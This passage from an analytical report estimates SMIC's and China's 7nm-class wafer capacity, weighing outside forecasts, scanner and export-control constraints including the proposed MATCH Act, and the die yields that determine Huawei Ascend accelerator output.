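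A fall in phone chips' share of revenue also doesn't necessarily mean that SMIC has moved advanced capacity from Kirin phone processors to Ascend accelerators, although the two compete for the same lines. Phones fell from 21.5% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2025 to 14.3% a year later, but *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* (付 and 王, 2026), a note from Everbright Securities, reports that SMIC gave the capacity freed by phone and some consumer chips to specialty memory, BCD and similar products.

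SMIC doesn't publish the price of an advanced wafer, which makes its accounts less useful for estimating advanced capacity. SMIC's average revenue across all wafers in the third quarter was about $1,008 per 8-inch equivalent by 凤凰网's calculation, or $2,270 per 12-inch equivalent. If it sold 45,000 advanced wafers a month, every $1,000 in their price would account for $135 million a quarter, or 4.4% of its wafer revenue. Advanced wafers would therefore make up 22% of that revenue at an illustrative price of $5,000 each, and 44% at $10,000. An analyst who knew the actual price could check whether that much advanced revenue is plausible given the rest of SMIC's business.

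### The outside figures

The 45,000 wpm in that example is SemiAnalysis's September 2025 estimate of SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below by the end of that year. SemiAnalysis forecast 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these numbers conservative. The Financial Times had reported a few days earlier that SMIC planned to double its 7nm capacity in 2026, according to TrendForce's *SMIC 1H25 Net Profit Rises 35.6%, 7nm Capacity Reportedly to Double* (2025).

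In February 2026, Nikkei Asia published figures for advanced chip output across all of China. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) lists output of fewer than 20,000 wafers at the time, a goal of 100,000 within one to two years, and a more aggressive goal of adding 500,000 wafers of capacity by 2030. Reuters gives no time unit, but such figures are normally monthly, and Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* treats them as monthly.

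| Date | Source of the figure | Figure | What it covers | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Financial Times, via TrendForce | Capacity doubles in 2026 | SMIC, 7nm | Plan, with no starting level |
| September 2025 | SemiAnalysis | 45,000 wpm at end-2025 | SMIC, 7nm and below | Estimate of capacity |
| September 2025 | SemiAnalysis | 60,000 wpm in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027 | SMIC, 7nm and below | Forecast of capacity |
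| February 2026 | Nikkei Asia, via Reuters | Under 20,000 wpm | China, "relatively advanced" chips | Reported output |
| February 2026 | Nikkei Asia, via Reuters | 100,000 wpm in one to two years | China, "relatively advanced" chips | Target for output |
| February 2026 | Nikkei Asia, via Reuters | 500,000 wpm more by 2030 | China | Target for capacity |
| Early 2026 | UBS, via Tom's Hardware | 30,000–50,000 wpm in 2025 and 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026 | Several "advanced" fabs in China | Probably capacity added in each year |
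| Early 2026 | UBS, via Tom's Hardware | 150,000–160,000 wpm by end-2027 | China, "advanced" | Target for capacity |

### What UBS was counting

UBS, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, describes a "combined capacity expansion" at several advanced fabs, which rises from 30,000–50,000 wpm in 2025 to 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026. These figures measure added capacity, but Tom's Hardware treats the 2025 range as the capacity that China already had at 22nm, 28nm and below. From this it infers that SMIC's 7nm-capable lines must produce considerably less.

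The bank's 2027 target of 150,000–160,000 wpm supports reading the two ranges as additions. If they were levels, China would have 50,000 to 60,000 wpm in 2026 and would need another 90,000 to 110,000 in a single year to reach the target. If they are additions, China gains 80,000 to 110,000 wpm over the two years and needs another 40,000 to 80,000 in 2027, minus any capacity it had before 2025. Capacity would then grow at a fairly steady pace. This arithmetic isn't conclusive, because an official target can be unrealistic.

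It is less certain which nodes the UBS figure covers. In the quoted passage UBS writes only "advanced", and Tom's Hardware adds the 22nm and 28nm boundary in its own description. The same article cites a SemiAnalysis model in which SMIC alone approaches 50,000 wpm on advanced nodes in 2025. If UBS's 30,000 to 50,000 wpm were China's total capacity at 28nm and below, the two figures could hardly both be right, because SMIC's most advanced lines would equal or exceed the whole country's capacity across a much wider range of nodes. The UBS range is best read as new capacity in 2025, on nodes that may include some less dense than 7nm, so it shouldn't be used as an estimate of SMIC's 7nm-class capacity.

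### Why the figures disagree

The hardest figures to reconcile are SemiAnalysis's 45,000 and Nikkei Asia's 20,000. Nikkei Asia's figure covers all of China and SemiAnalysis's covers only SMIC, so Nikkei Asia's should be larger, but it is less than half of SemiAnalysis's. The choice of nodes doesn't seem to explain the gap, because Nikkei Asia's "relatively advanced" chips include the 7nm level, according to TrendForce.

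The difference between capacity and output could explain some of the gap. A factory may have installed tools that are not yet qualified for production, or it may lack orders or a supporting machine. Output also trails capacity while a line is growing.

SMIC's utilisation shows how much of the gap idle lines could explain. In the first quarter of 2026, when Nikkei Asia published its report, SMIC left 6.9% of its total capacity unused, or about 33,000 12-inch wafers a month. For SemiAnalysis and Nikkei Asia both to be right, at least 25,000 of those would have had to be on the advanced lines, even though AI chip designers were queueing for them. By the third quarter, utilisation had reached 97.3%, which left about 13,400 wafers a month unused across the company. If SMIC had working capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month by then, it must have been using at least 31,600 of that.

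This calculation has two weaknesses besides the uncertain unit. SMIC may leave unqualified lines out of its capacity while SemiAnalysis includes them. A factory can also run above its rated capacity, as Hua Hong did in the second quarter of 2026, when it reported 102.8% utilization, so heavy use of SMIC's mature lines could hide more idle capacity elsewhere. Still, large idle advanced lines are a weaker explanation now than they were in February. SemiAnalysis's estimate may also have been too high, or the figure from Nikkei Asia's sources too low.

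These figures can also be checked against SMIC's plan to add about 40,000 12-inch wafers of monthly capacity in 2026 across all nodes, including mature ones. SemiAnalysis's forecast fits that plan because it requires 15,000 of those wafers to be advanced. The doubling in the Financial Times report is harder to judge because its size depends on the starting level. Doubling from 20,000 would use half of the planned additions, while doubling from 45,000 would require more than all of them unless SMIC converted older lines to 7nm-class production. Such a conversion would not increase the company's total capacity and could reduce it.

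The additions UBS gives for 2026 are larger than SMIC's entire plan, so they only make sense if other companies are building much of the new capacity. The same is true of the target Nikkei Asia reports if China is to reach it in one year. Over two years, SMIC could in principle supply the extra 80,000 wafers at its 2026 pace, but it would have to stop adding mature capacity.

The figures for 2027 are closer than they look. SemiAnalysis forecasts 80,000 wpm at SMIC, and Nikkei Asia's sources hope for 100,000 in all of China by early 2028 at the latest. Both could be right if Hua Hong and the Huawei-linked plants contribute the other 20,000. UBS's target is 50% higher than Nikkei Asia's, possibly because it defines "advanced" more broadly. Averaging the forecast with the targets would mix what an analyst expects with what somebody wants, so the result would be neither a forecast nor a target.

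China's goal for 2030 is to add 500,000 wafers a month, slightly more than SMIC's total capacity today across all its processes. Reuters and the text of the Tom's Hardware article both describe the 500,000 as an addition, although the article's headline gives it as the total China wants to reach. Together with the earlier target of 100,000, the extra 500,000 would bring China to 600,000.

The SemiAnalysis series is the most usable of these figures for SMIC because it is specific to the company, defines the node and gives capacity for each year. Nikkei Asia's figure of 20,000 is a reasonable low case. Both predate most of 2026, so neither includes any lines SMIC has brought into production since February.

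### From a year-end rate to a year's wafers

A capacity figure for the end of a year overstates what the factory makes during that year if it is expanding. Suppose that SMIC had 45,000 wpm at the end of 2025 and reaches 60,000 at the end of 2026, with capacity rising by the same amount each month. Multiplying the final rate by twelve gives

60,000 × 12 = 720,000 wafers.

But the average rate over the year is only 52,500, so SMIC could start

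52,500 × 12 = 630,000 wafers.

The first method is 14% too high. If SMIC installed all of the new tools in December, it could start just 540,000.

If a wafer spends three months in the factory, the wafers SMIC finishes in 2026 are those it started between October 2025 and September 2026. With the same steady expansion, SMIC would start an average of 48,750 wafers a month in that period, or 585,000 in total. The year-end rate therefore overstates output by 23%. Factories also rarely run at full capacity. SMIC aims for around 95% utilisation, which would cut the 630,000 starts to about 600,000.

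The error grows with the speed of the expansion. If China's capacity rose steadily from 20,000 wpm to Nikkei Asia's target of 100,000 over two years, it would start about 480,000 wafers in the first year, compared with 1.2 million a year at the target rate.

If SMIC had stayed at 20,000 wpm throughout 2026, it would have started 240,000 wafers. The SemiAnalysis forecast is about 2.6 times the low case, before any assumption about how many wafers go to AI chips.

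### Where SMIC's advanced lines are

SMIC's results list factories for 8-inch and 12-inch wafers in Shanghai, Beijing, Tianjin and Shenzhen, without identifying the processes used in each. According to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis places the advanced lines in all of these cities except Tianjin.

A new SMIC factory in one of the three cities may not make advanced chips. The company also runs mature processes there, and the same clean room can hold equipment for several nodes. Analysts can therefore learn less from announcements of buildings and their planned capacity than they could from knowing which tools are inside.

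### Plants linked to Huawei

SMIC is no longer the only company building 7nm-class capacity. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that a factory dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of the year and two more would follow in 2026. At full capacity, the three together could exceed the current output of SMIC's comparable lines, as reported by TrendForce.

This comparison is easy to overstate because it sets the future maximum of the three plants against SMIC's output in 2025, and SMIC has been expanding too. Two weeks later, SemiAnalysis repeated a stronger version, that Huawei's factories together could produce more than SMIC as early as 2026. Neither version includes a wafer count.

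The evidence that Huawei is spending heavily is better. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei bought $7.3 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing two years earlier, which made it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. The equipment maker SiCarrier, which SemiAnalysis describes as Huawei's own tool company, had recently raised $2.8 billion. SemiAnalysis believes the money is paying for factories that Huawei owns and staffs. But Huawei wants to make memory and do its own packaging as well as produce logic dies, and it buys some machines to copy them. An analyst can't estimate Huawei's 7nm wafer capacity from this spending without knowing how much goes to each use.

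The companies involved include PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao Technologies, both in southern China. TrendForce, citing Nikkei Asia, describes PengXinWei as an important base for Huawei's chip development and pilot production. Dongguan Guangmao aims to make chips more advanced than 10nm. A third company, the memory maker JHICC, supports the expansion by letting Chinese firms test new equipment and materials on a working production line, but it adds no logic wafers of its own.

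An estimate for 2026 should include output from Huawei's plants only where there is evidence of volume production, because pilot lines make few wafers while engineers develop a process, and those wafers may never reach a customer. SemiAnalysis reported in September 2025 that Huawei still relied on SMIC for all its high-volume chip production in China. In February 2026, Tom's Hardware still described SMIC as the only Chinese company able to make 7nm-class chips.

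### Hua Hong's 7nm line

The group that owns Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, has since started making 7nm-class chips. heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* (2026) cites a Reuters report that output would reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Huawei helped set up the production line, and Biren plans to use it. heise considered it plausible that Hua Hong had adopted SMIC's process, which is consistent with the later finding by STEEL Team and colleagues that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to HLMC.

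The initial volume is small. At 5,000 wafers a month, for example, the line would have one-twelfth of the capacity SemiAnalysis forecasts for SMIC in 2026. The line could still matter a great deal to Biren, which otherwise has to wait behind Huawei and other chip designers that SMIC favours.

Hua Hong's capacity totals are no better than SMIC's for tracking this growth. TrendForce reports that the listed company, Hua Hong Semiconductor, had capacity for 508,000 8-inch equivalents a month at the end of June 2026, up from 489,000 three months earlier. Its next large project, Fab 9B in Wuxi, will have room for 55,000 12-inch wafers a month, but these are for specialty processes. Hua Hong Semiconductor is also buying HLMC, and regulators approved the deal in July. Once the listed company includes HLMC's lines in its accounts, its reported total will jump even without new machines.

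Whether to add Hua Hong and the Huawei plants to SMIC's capacity depends on the starting figure. Nikkei Asia's target already includes them, so adding them again would count the same wafers twice. SemiAnalysis's 60,000 wpm covers SMIC alone, so a national total for late 2026 would add several thousand wpm for Hua Hong, plus the capacity of Huawei's own plants, for which nobody has published a figure.

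## Checking whether the planned capacity can be equipped

SemiAnalysis's forecast of 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027 assumes that SMIC can get enough machines. A 7nm-class line without EUV depends mainly on four groups of tools. Immersion scanners expose the densest layers, using water between the lens and the wafer to print finer detail. Deposition tools lay down films, and etchers cut patterns into them. Inspection and metrology tools detect defects and measure whether each layer lines up with the one below.

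The group of machines with the least capacity limits the whole line, so a factory with spare scanners can still lose output while it waits for etchers. SMIC may already have this problem, since Zhao said in February that some of its new equipment still lacked companion machines. He did not say which machines were missing.

Multipatterning adds work for all four groups of tools. Besides the scanner's exposures, every spacer film needs deposition and etching, and every extra cut needs an alignment check. The number of scanners therefore sets only an upper limit on what the line can produce.

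### How many scanners the forecast needs

The number of wafers that a group of scanners can support is

wafers per month = scanners × wafers per hour × working hours per month ÷ exposures per wafer

ASML rates its NXT:1980Di, an older immersion scanner, at 275 wafers an hour. Maintenance, test wafers, repeated exposures and gaps in the queue take time, so the example below assumes the machine works at its rated speed for 60% of the roughly 730 hours in a month, or 438 hours. One scanner can make 275 × 438 = 120,450 exposures a month.

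SMIC has not published the number of immersion exposures an N+3 wafer needs, but the wire spacings that STEEL Team and colleagues measured allow a partial count:

- M0, the finest wiring layer, takes up to five exposures under the scheme in SMIC's patent application.
- M1, M2 and M3, at 38, 40 and 44 nm, are too fine for a single exposure. Each needs at least two, one for the cores and one for the cuts.
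- M4, M5 and M6, at 80 to 82 nm, need one each.

That makes about 14 exposures for seven wiring layers. The fins and gates need at least two each, bringing the count to 18. The contacts and the vertical connections between wiring layers add many more, so this example uses a total of 40. One scanner can then support 120,450 ÷ 40 = 3,011 wafers a month. SMIC would need 20 scanners for 60,000 wafers a month and 27 for 80,000.

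These numbers are small for a company of SMIC's size, and they stay fairly small under more pessimistic assumptions. If each wafer needs 60 exposures and scanners work only 40% of the time, 60,000 wafers a month would take 45 machines. SMIC does not disclose how many immersion scanners it has, but it also uses them for mature processes such as 28nm, so it could move some to its advanced lines. It would lose many more mature wafers than it gained in advanced ones. If a 28nm wafer needs eight immersion exposures, a scanner that supports 3,000 N+3 wafers could have supported 15,000 28nm wafers.

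By the same formula, denser processes need more exposures. N+2's M0 wires are 40 nm apart, so two exposures could be enough for that layer, while N+3 needs five. On the projected N+4, M1 and M2 would probably both need quadruple patterning, which would raise each from two exposures to five. The other layers stay the same in the table.

| | Exposures per wafer | Wafers per scanner per month | Transistors per scanner (N+3 = 100) |
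|---|---|---|---|
| N+2 | 37 | 3,255 | 89 |
| N+3 | 40 | 3,011 | 100 |
| N+4, projected | 46 | 2,618 | 106 |

N+4 would fit about 22% more transistors on each wafer than N+3, but the same scanners would produce only 6% more transistors because each wafer would need more exposures, so they would finish fewer wafers. If N+4 needed 49 exposures per wafer, the gain would disappear. SMIC could avoid the loss of wafer output by using SiCarrier's patented three-mask scheme for all three of the finest wiring layers. N+4 would then need 40 exposures, the same as N+3 in this example.

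The calculation treats all scanners as interchangeable, but older machines align layers less accurately. Engineers may also send a wafer back to the same machine for layers that have to match closely, even when another machine is free.

### Controls on new machines

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan each have their own export controls on chipmaking equipment. According to TrendForce, the US restricts exports to China of certain tools for advanced logic and memory, with stricter licensing for particular companies and factories. The Dutch government does not let ASML sell EUV machines to China. It also requires export licences for immersion scanners, including the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i since September 2024. Japan has required export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023.

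Suppliers can sometimes ship equipment that requires an export licence. SemiAnalysis reported in September 2025 that ASML could still ship NXT:1980 scanners to China, including to certain SMIC facilities.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tools | Restrictions on certain tools for advanced logic and memory | EUV banned; licences for immersion scanners | Licences for 23 types of equipment |
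| Particular factories | Stricter rules for SMIC, other listed companies and advanced factories | Some SMIC sites could still receive older scanners in 2025 | Licences decided by the Japanese government |
| Spare parts | Restricted at advanced factories | ASML still replaces parts | Tokyo Electron still replaces parts |
| Servicing | Banned for US toolmakers at advanced factories | Allowed | Allowed |

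The last two rows rely mainly on *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a mid-2026 analysis from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The analysis found no substantive update to US equipment controls since December 2024.

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered several companies to halt certain shipments to two Hua Hong facilities that officials believed might make China's most advanced chips, two people told Freifeld of Reuters. Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, the largest American toolmakers, were believed to be among the companies. The department used "is-informed" letters, which let it impose licence requirements on specific companies without writing a general rule, as The Star's *US companies to halt AI chip shipments to China* (2026) explains. The letters affect Hua Hong's plan to make several thousand 7nm wafers a month, but not what SMIC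 can buy.

Washington has meanwhile suspended a broader measure, the Affiliates Rule, which would extend restrictions on listed companies to firms they own at least half of. That would make it harder to buy tools through a subsidiary that is not itself on the list. The rule was published in September 2025 and suspended two months later, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

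The US rule of November 2026 that pushed Chinese chip designers out of foreign foundries has little effect on SMIC's equipment supply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the rule's main changes, and none is a new control on chipmaking tools.

### The MATCH Act

A bill introduced in both houses of Congress in April 2026, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would go much further. It would press allies to adopt controls as strict as the American ones, and impose US controls on their companies if they refused. The US claims this power because foreign tools contain American technology or parts.

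According to Senate Democrats, the April version would have banned sales of immersion scanners and cryogenic etchers to any factory in China, whether for advanced or older chips. Cryogenic etchers cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, says the House version covered every factory run by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and China's two main memory makers. Under that version, SMIC could not have avoided the controls by ordering scanners for a 28nm line and using them for N+3.

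*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026), offered in June, is more detailed. It would give US agencies 90 days to identify "chokepoint" tools and the factories that need controls. The review would also consider components, including deep-ultraviolet light sources, optics and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place. Allies would have 240 days from enactment to adopt matching controls, and the Commerce Department could extend that deadline once by up to 60 days. Foreign-owned factories already operating in China would be exempt from the countrywide ban, and the law would expire after five years.

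On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released an annual defence bill that includes the MATCH Act. The House had not yet voted on the bill when *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) was published. The article quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who said this version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of US technology in several critical tools that China can now buy.

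Opposition among allies is strong. Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Shortly before the defence bill came out, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington to lobby against the measure. It also cited Senator Ruben Gallego's view that the proposal was too broad and might have to wait until next year. Both houses can still change or drop the text.

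### Why servicing could matter more than sales

A ban on servicing could reduce the capacity SMIC already has, whereas a ban on new scanners would limit its growth. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to calibrate machines, carry out preventive maintenance and replace worn parts. American companies are not allowed to do this work at advanced factories, but their Dutch and Japanese competitors are, even on machines they can no longer sell there.

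Lost servicing appears in the scanner formula as fewer working hours. If SMIC's scanners worked 30% of the time instead of 60%, the 20 machines in the example would support 30,000 wafers a month. SMIC would have to double its fleet to get back to 60,000.

Forecasts of the damage from a servicing ban vary widely. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think the affected tools would all stop working within a year. ChinaTalk itself doubts that the factories would stop, because most of the field engineers are Chinese, live locally and could work for someone else if the foreign companies left. Parts are a harder problem, because a DUV scanner periodically needs a new laser light source, usually from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. The Chinese company RSLaser might be able to supply a replacement, and unauthorised vendors already sell copies of many tool parts. Nobody has tested how long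 a 7nm-class line could run this way.

The June text of the bill would have required a licence for servicing at the listed factories, so its effect would have depended on how many licences governments granted. If the president signed a law with the June deadlines at the end of December 2026, allies would have until late August 2027 to act, or late October with the extension. SMIC could therefore spend most of 2027 buying parts and machines. The drafters evidently expected stockpiling, since any extension would require officials to report on steps against it.

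### How SMIC buys ahead of the rules

According to SemiAnalysis, SMIC has stockpiled equipment in this way for years as part of its expansion. Washington usually signals new controls well in advance, so Chinese companies can guess what the controls will cover and order several years' worth of equipment.

Chinese chipmakers have also kept buying equipment after the American rules took effect. The US routinely exempts Dutch and Japanese companies from its equipment rules because their governments have their own controls. But these governments often take six months to match a new American restriction, and sometimes never do. Japanese suppliers have used the delay to sell at higher margins, with customers paying extra for fast delivery. SemiAnalysis adds that neither country has matching controls on re-exports, so a restricted machine can reach China through a third country.

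Older scanners are a different gap because using it requires no delay or deception. SemiAnalysis considers the NXT:1980 fully capable of 7nm-class logic, and probably of denser processes if the buyer accepts low throughput and yield or the state provides subsidies. The scanner calculation supports this on throughput, since a fleet of NXT:1980s running at their rated speed could handle SMIC's forecast volume.

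Components are harder still to control. A Chinese toolmaker can buy vacuum valves or power supplies abroad and use them in its own machines. SemiAnalysis names VAT Group, a Swiss valve maker, as one supplier that existing controls would not stop.

### What SMIC and Huawei have bought

SMIC does not publish a list of its machines, and its capital spending includes buildings and mature production lines as well as advanced tools. Capacity kept growing in 2026 while spending slowed, which is consistent with SMIC installing machines it bought earlier, but late deliveries could produce the same pattern.

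SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on equipment in 2024, 27% more than in 2023. That implies about $5.7 billion in 2023 and $13 billion over the two years. Elsewhere in the same article, SemiAnalysis says Huawei has bought "over $9B" of tools for its factories and for reverse engineering. The two figures are compatible only if the second is a loose minimum or leaves out some purchases. SemiAnalysis also raises the possibility that Chinese buyers have diverted more than $30 billion of imported equipment to companies other than the declared customer, but it does not show how much of this, if any, reached Huawei or SMIC.

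Suppliers' accounts show how much China as a whole has been buying. In 2025 many key toolmakers earned well over 40% of their revenue there, according to SemiAnalysis. China accounted for about a third of ASML's system sales that year, but only around 20% of its sales in 2026, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). Even so, the bill puts up to $9 billion in sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

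China's share of ASML's sales can fall even when Chinese factories have enough scanners. ASML's sales elsewhere may have grown faster, and customers that stockpiled in earlier years need fewer new machines now. The figures also combine SMIC with memory makers and dozens of factories that make older chips. Since 60,000 advanced wafers a month may need only 20 to 45 immersion scanners, SMIC's purchases for its 7nm-class lines could rise or fall sharply without much effect on ASML's total.

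### Chinese lithography machines

Reports of a Chinese breakthrough in chipmaking tools can refer to any of three different stages. A prototype shows that a machine can perform its basic function in a laboratory. In a trial, a chip factory runs the machine on test wafers and compares the results with those of its existing tools. In volume use, the factory relies on the machine to make chips for sale, at an acceptable speed and yield. Machines can spend years in the first two stages.

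Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI expects that China's own advanced lithography machines will probably not arrive until after 2030. None of the capacity forecasts for 2026 or 2027 depends on these machines.

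Immersion scanners are further along. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing one from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up linked to SiCarrier. The machine was designed for 28nm production, and SMIC hoped to reach 7nm with multipatterning. To replace an ASML scanner, it would have to align repeated exposures to within a few nanometres, hour after hour. Its speed would matter too, because a slow scanner adds less capacity than a count of installed machines suggests. If it exposed 100 wafers an hour and worked the same number of hours as in the earlier example, SMIC would need 55 machines for 60,000 wafers a month.

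Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) is China's longest-established lithography company. It sells scanners for older processes and has worked on an immersion model for years, but there is no public evidence that any factory uses it for volume production at 7nm. If China's ASML machines stopped working, advanced chipmaking there could stop for some years, according to ChinaTalk.

### Etch, deposition and inspection

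Chinese companies are much closer to replacing foreign etchers and deposition tools. ChinaTalk judges their technology to be at or near the level that advanced chips require. The leading suppliers, AMEC and Naura, already sell to commercial factories. Their tools may process fewer wafers an hour than foreign ones, and the two companies could not quickly build enough to replace everything Tokyo Electron has installed. A factory can make up for slower etchers by buying more, as long as it has the floor space and the money.

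This strength suits SMIC's process, because spacer patterning shifts much of the work from the scanner to deposition and etching tools. SMIC could therefore expand its 7nm-class lines with a growing share of Chinese tools while still relying on ASML scanners for the exposures.

SiCarrier is trying to make nearly all the equipment a chip production line needs. The Star reports that it supported Hua Hong's development of a 7nm process, which began in 2025. That work gave SiCarrier's engineers access to a factory. The Star does not say which SiCarrier tools the line uses or whether any of them process production wafers.

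The evidence is thinnest for inspection and metrology tools. SiCarrier showed some at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025, but exhibiting them is little evidence of how well they find defects. The harm from weak inspection tools may also go unnoticed, because a factory can keep starting the same number of wafers while its engineers take longer to learn why dies fail. A shortage of good tools therefore leads to poor yield rather than lower capacity. American companies, especially KLA, are strong in this field, and US rules already keep them from servicing advanced Chinese factories.

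### Whether the controls have worked

STEEL Team and colleagues conclude that the lack of EUV has made advanced manufacturing more expensive and complicated for China but has not stopped it. Their comparison of N+3 with TSMC's N6 is the best evidence for this view, because double patterning was enough for the N6 layers they examined. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of export controls, because TSMC also has far more experience. Similarly, SemiAnalysis attributes SMIC's poor 7nm yields to export controls, an immature process and the difficulty of making large dies, but does not say how much each contributes.

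ASML argues that a blockade would backfire by speeding up Chinese toolmaking, 快科技 reports. ASML has a commercial interest in this argument, but independent evidence supports it. Investors have put large sums into SiCarrier, and the restrictions have given Chinese factories a reason to try domestic tools they might otherwise have ignored. Chip-design software offers a precedent. After Huawei lost access to the leading American programs, it developed its own with Chinese partners and used them for several generations of phone processors, according to STEEL Team and colleagues. But Beijing was subsidising domestic toolmakers long before the US restricted advanced equipment in 2022, so some of this progress would have happened anyway.

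The two views are easier to reconcile when each type of tool is considered separately. In etch and deposition, Chinese suppliers were close enough to the frontier to benefit from a protected market. In lithography, the same pressure has so far produced prototypes and trials, and SMIC still needs extra steps on every wafer because it lacks EUV machines.

The speed of domestic toolmaking makes little difference to wafer output in 2026 and 2027, because SMIC can use machines it already owns or can still import. It matters far more for China's reported goal of adding capacity for 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030. If all of them were N+3 wafers, China would need about 166 more immersion machines, based on the scanner example, and each would also need parts and servicing.

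## Converting wafers into working AI processor dies

One of SMIC's advanced wafers might hold more than 300 working phone processors but only about 14 working dies for Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator. Estimates of AI chip output therefore depend heavily on die size and the number of defects on each wafer.

### How many dies fit on a wafer

A common approximation for rectangular dies on a round wafer is

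dies per wafer = π*d*² ÷ 4*A* − π*d* ÷ √(2*A*)

where *d* is the wafer's diameter and *A* is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge, which are a larger share of the total when the dies are large.

The 910C, Huawei's most capable AI chip of 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. Tom's Hardware reports that the compute die of the related Ascend 910B measures 21.32 by 31.22 mm, which gives the same area. For a 300 mm wafer, the formula gives

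106.3 − 25.8 = 80.5,

or 80 whole dies. The newer Ascend 950 has two compute dies of about 400 mm² each, according to Epoch AI, and a wafer holds

176.7 − 33.3 = 143.4,

or 143 of them. Both results are slightly too high because the formula ignores the saw lines between dies and the unusable rim of the wafer. A rim of 3 mm would lower the counts to 77 and 137.

### How many of them work

These are only candidate dies. Under the random-defect model, also called the Poisson model, the share without a defect is

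*Y* = e^(−*AD*)

SMIC doesn't publish its defect density, *D*. As an illustration, Epoch AI assumes that the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone processor that SMIC makes on N+2, yields 70%. Solving the model for *D* gives

*D* = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 cm² = 0.26 defects per cm².

At that density, the yield for the 910C's die is e^(−6.65 × 0.26), or about 18%, which leaves 14 good dies per wafer. The 950's die is smaller, so its yield is 35%, which leaves 50 good dies per wafer. Each accelerator needs two dies, so a line that starts 10,000 wafers a month for a year could supply enough dies for 0.85 million 910Cs or 3 million 950s, before packaging losses.

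A manufacturer can test dies before packaging and package only those that work, so the yield does not have to be squared for an accelerator that needs two good dies. Squaring the 910C's yield would lower the estimate from seven accelerators per wafer to about one.

The table shows what happens if the true defect density is half or double the illustrative one. The last two columns again assume 10,000 wafers a month.

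| Defects per cm² | Kirin 9020 yield | 910C die: yield and good dies per wafer | 950 die: yield and good dies per wafer | 910Cs a year | 950s a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 84% | 42%, 34 dies | 59%, 85 dies | 2.0 million | 5.1 million |
| 0.26 | 70% | 18%, 14 dies | 35%, 50 dies | 0.85 million | 3.0 million |
| 0.52 | 49% | 3%, 2.5 dies | 12%, 18 dies | 0.15 million | 1.1 million |

Between the first row and the last, the phone chip's yield falls by about two-fifths, while output of the 910C falls by a factor of 13. SMIC could therefore be running a good phone-chip business at a defect density that makes 910C production unworkable.

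The Poisson model is probably somewhat pessimistic about large dies. It spreads defects evenly at random, but real defects tend to cluster, so several can land on one die and spare its neighbours. A common correction is

*Y* = (1 + *AD*/α)^(−α)

where a smaller α means more clustering. With α = 2 and the same 70% yield for the phone chip, the 910C's die yields 26% and the 950's 41%. A wafer then gives 21 or 58 good dies.

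Repairing or working around defects can matter even more. According to Tom's Hardware, the 910B's die appears to have 25 AI cores, and a die with one faulty core may still be saleable if Huawei switches that core off. If the cores cover 60% of the die and Huawei accepts one dead core, the share of saleable dies would rise from 18% to 36% at 0.26 defects per cm². Sources that report yields rarely specify whether they include dies with a disabled core.

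### Why Huawei made the dies smaller

Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason the 950 uses a smaller die than the 910C. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, which has a more mature process, while the 950 is expected to depend much more on SMIC. About 1.8 times as many of the smaller dies fit on a wafer, and each is twice as likely to work, so SMIC gets about 3.6 times as many working dies from each wafer.

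In return, Huawei accepted a smaller total compute die area in each accelerator, 800 mm² instead of the 910C's 1,330 mm². If the 950 uses N+3, the denser process makes up part of the difference, because 800 mm² of N+3 holds about as many transistors as 976 mm² of N+2. That is still 27% fewer than two 910C dies would hold on N+2.

The 3.6-fold gain also assumes that both chips have the same defect density. N+3 is newer than N+2 and needs more patterning steps, so its defect density may well be higher. If N+3 has 0.52 defects per cm², twice the 0.26 assumed for N+2, a wafer gives 18 good 950 dies compared with 14 for the 910C, which removes most of the gain. The two designs break even when N+3 has about 0.58 defects per cm², or 2.2 times the density assumed for N+2.

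### Reported yields

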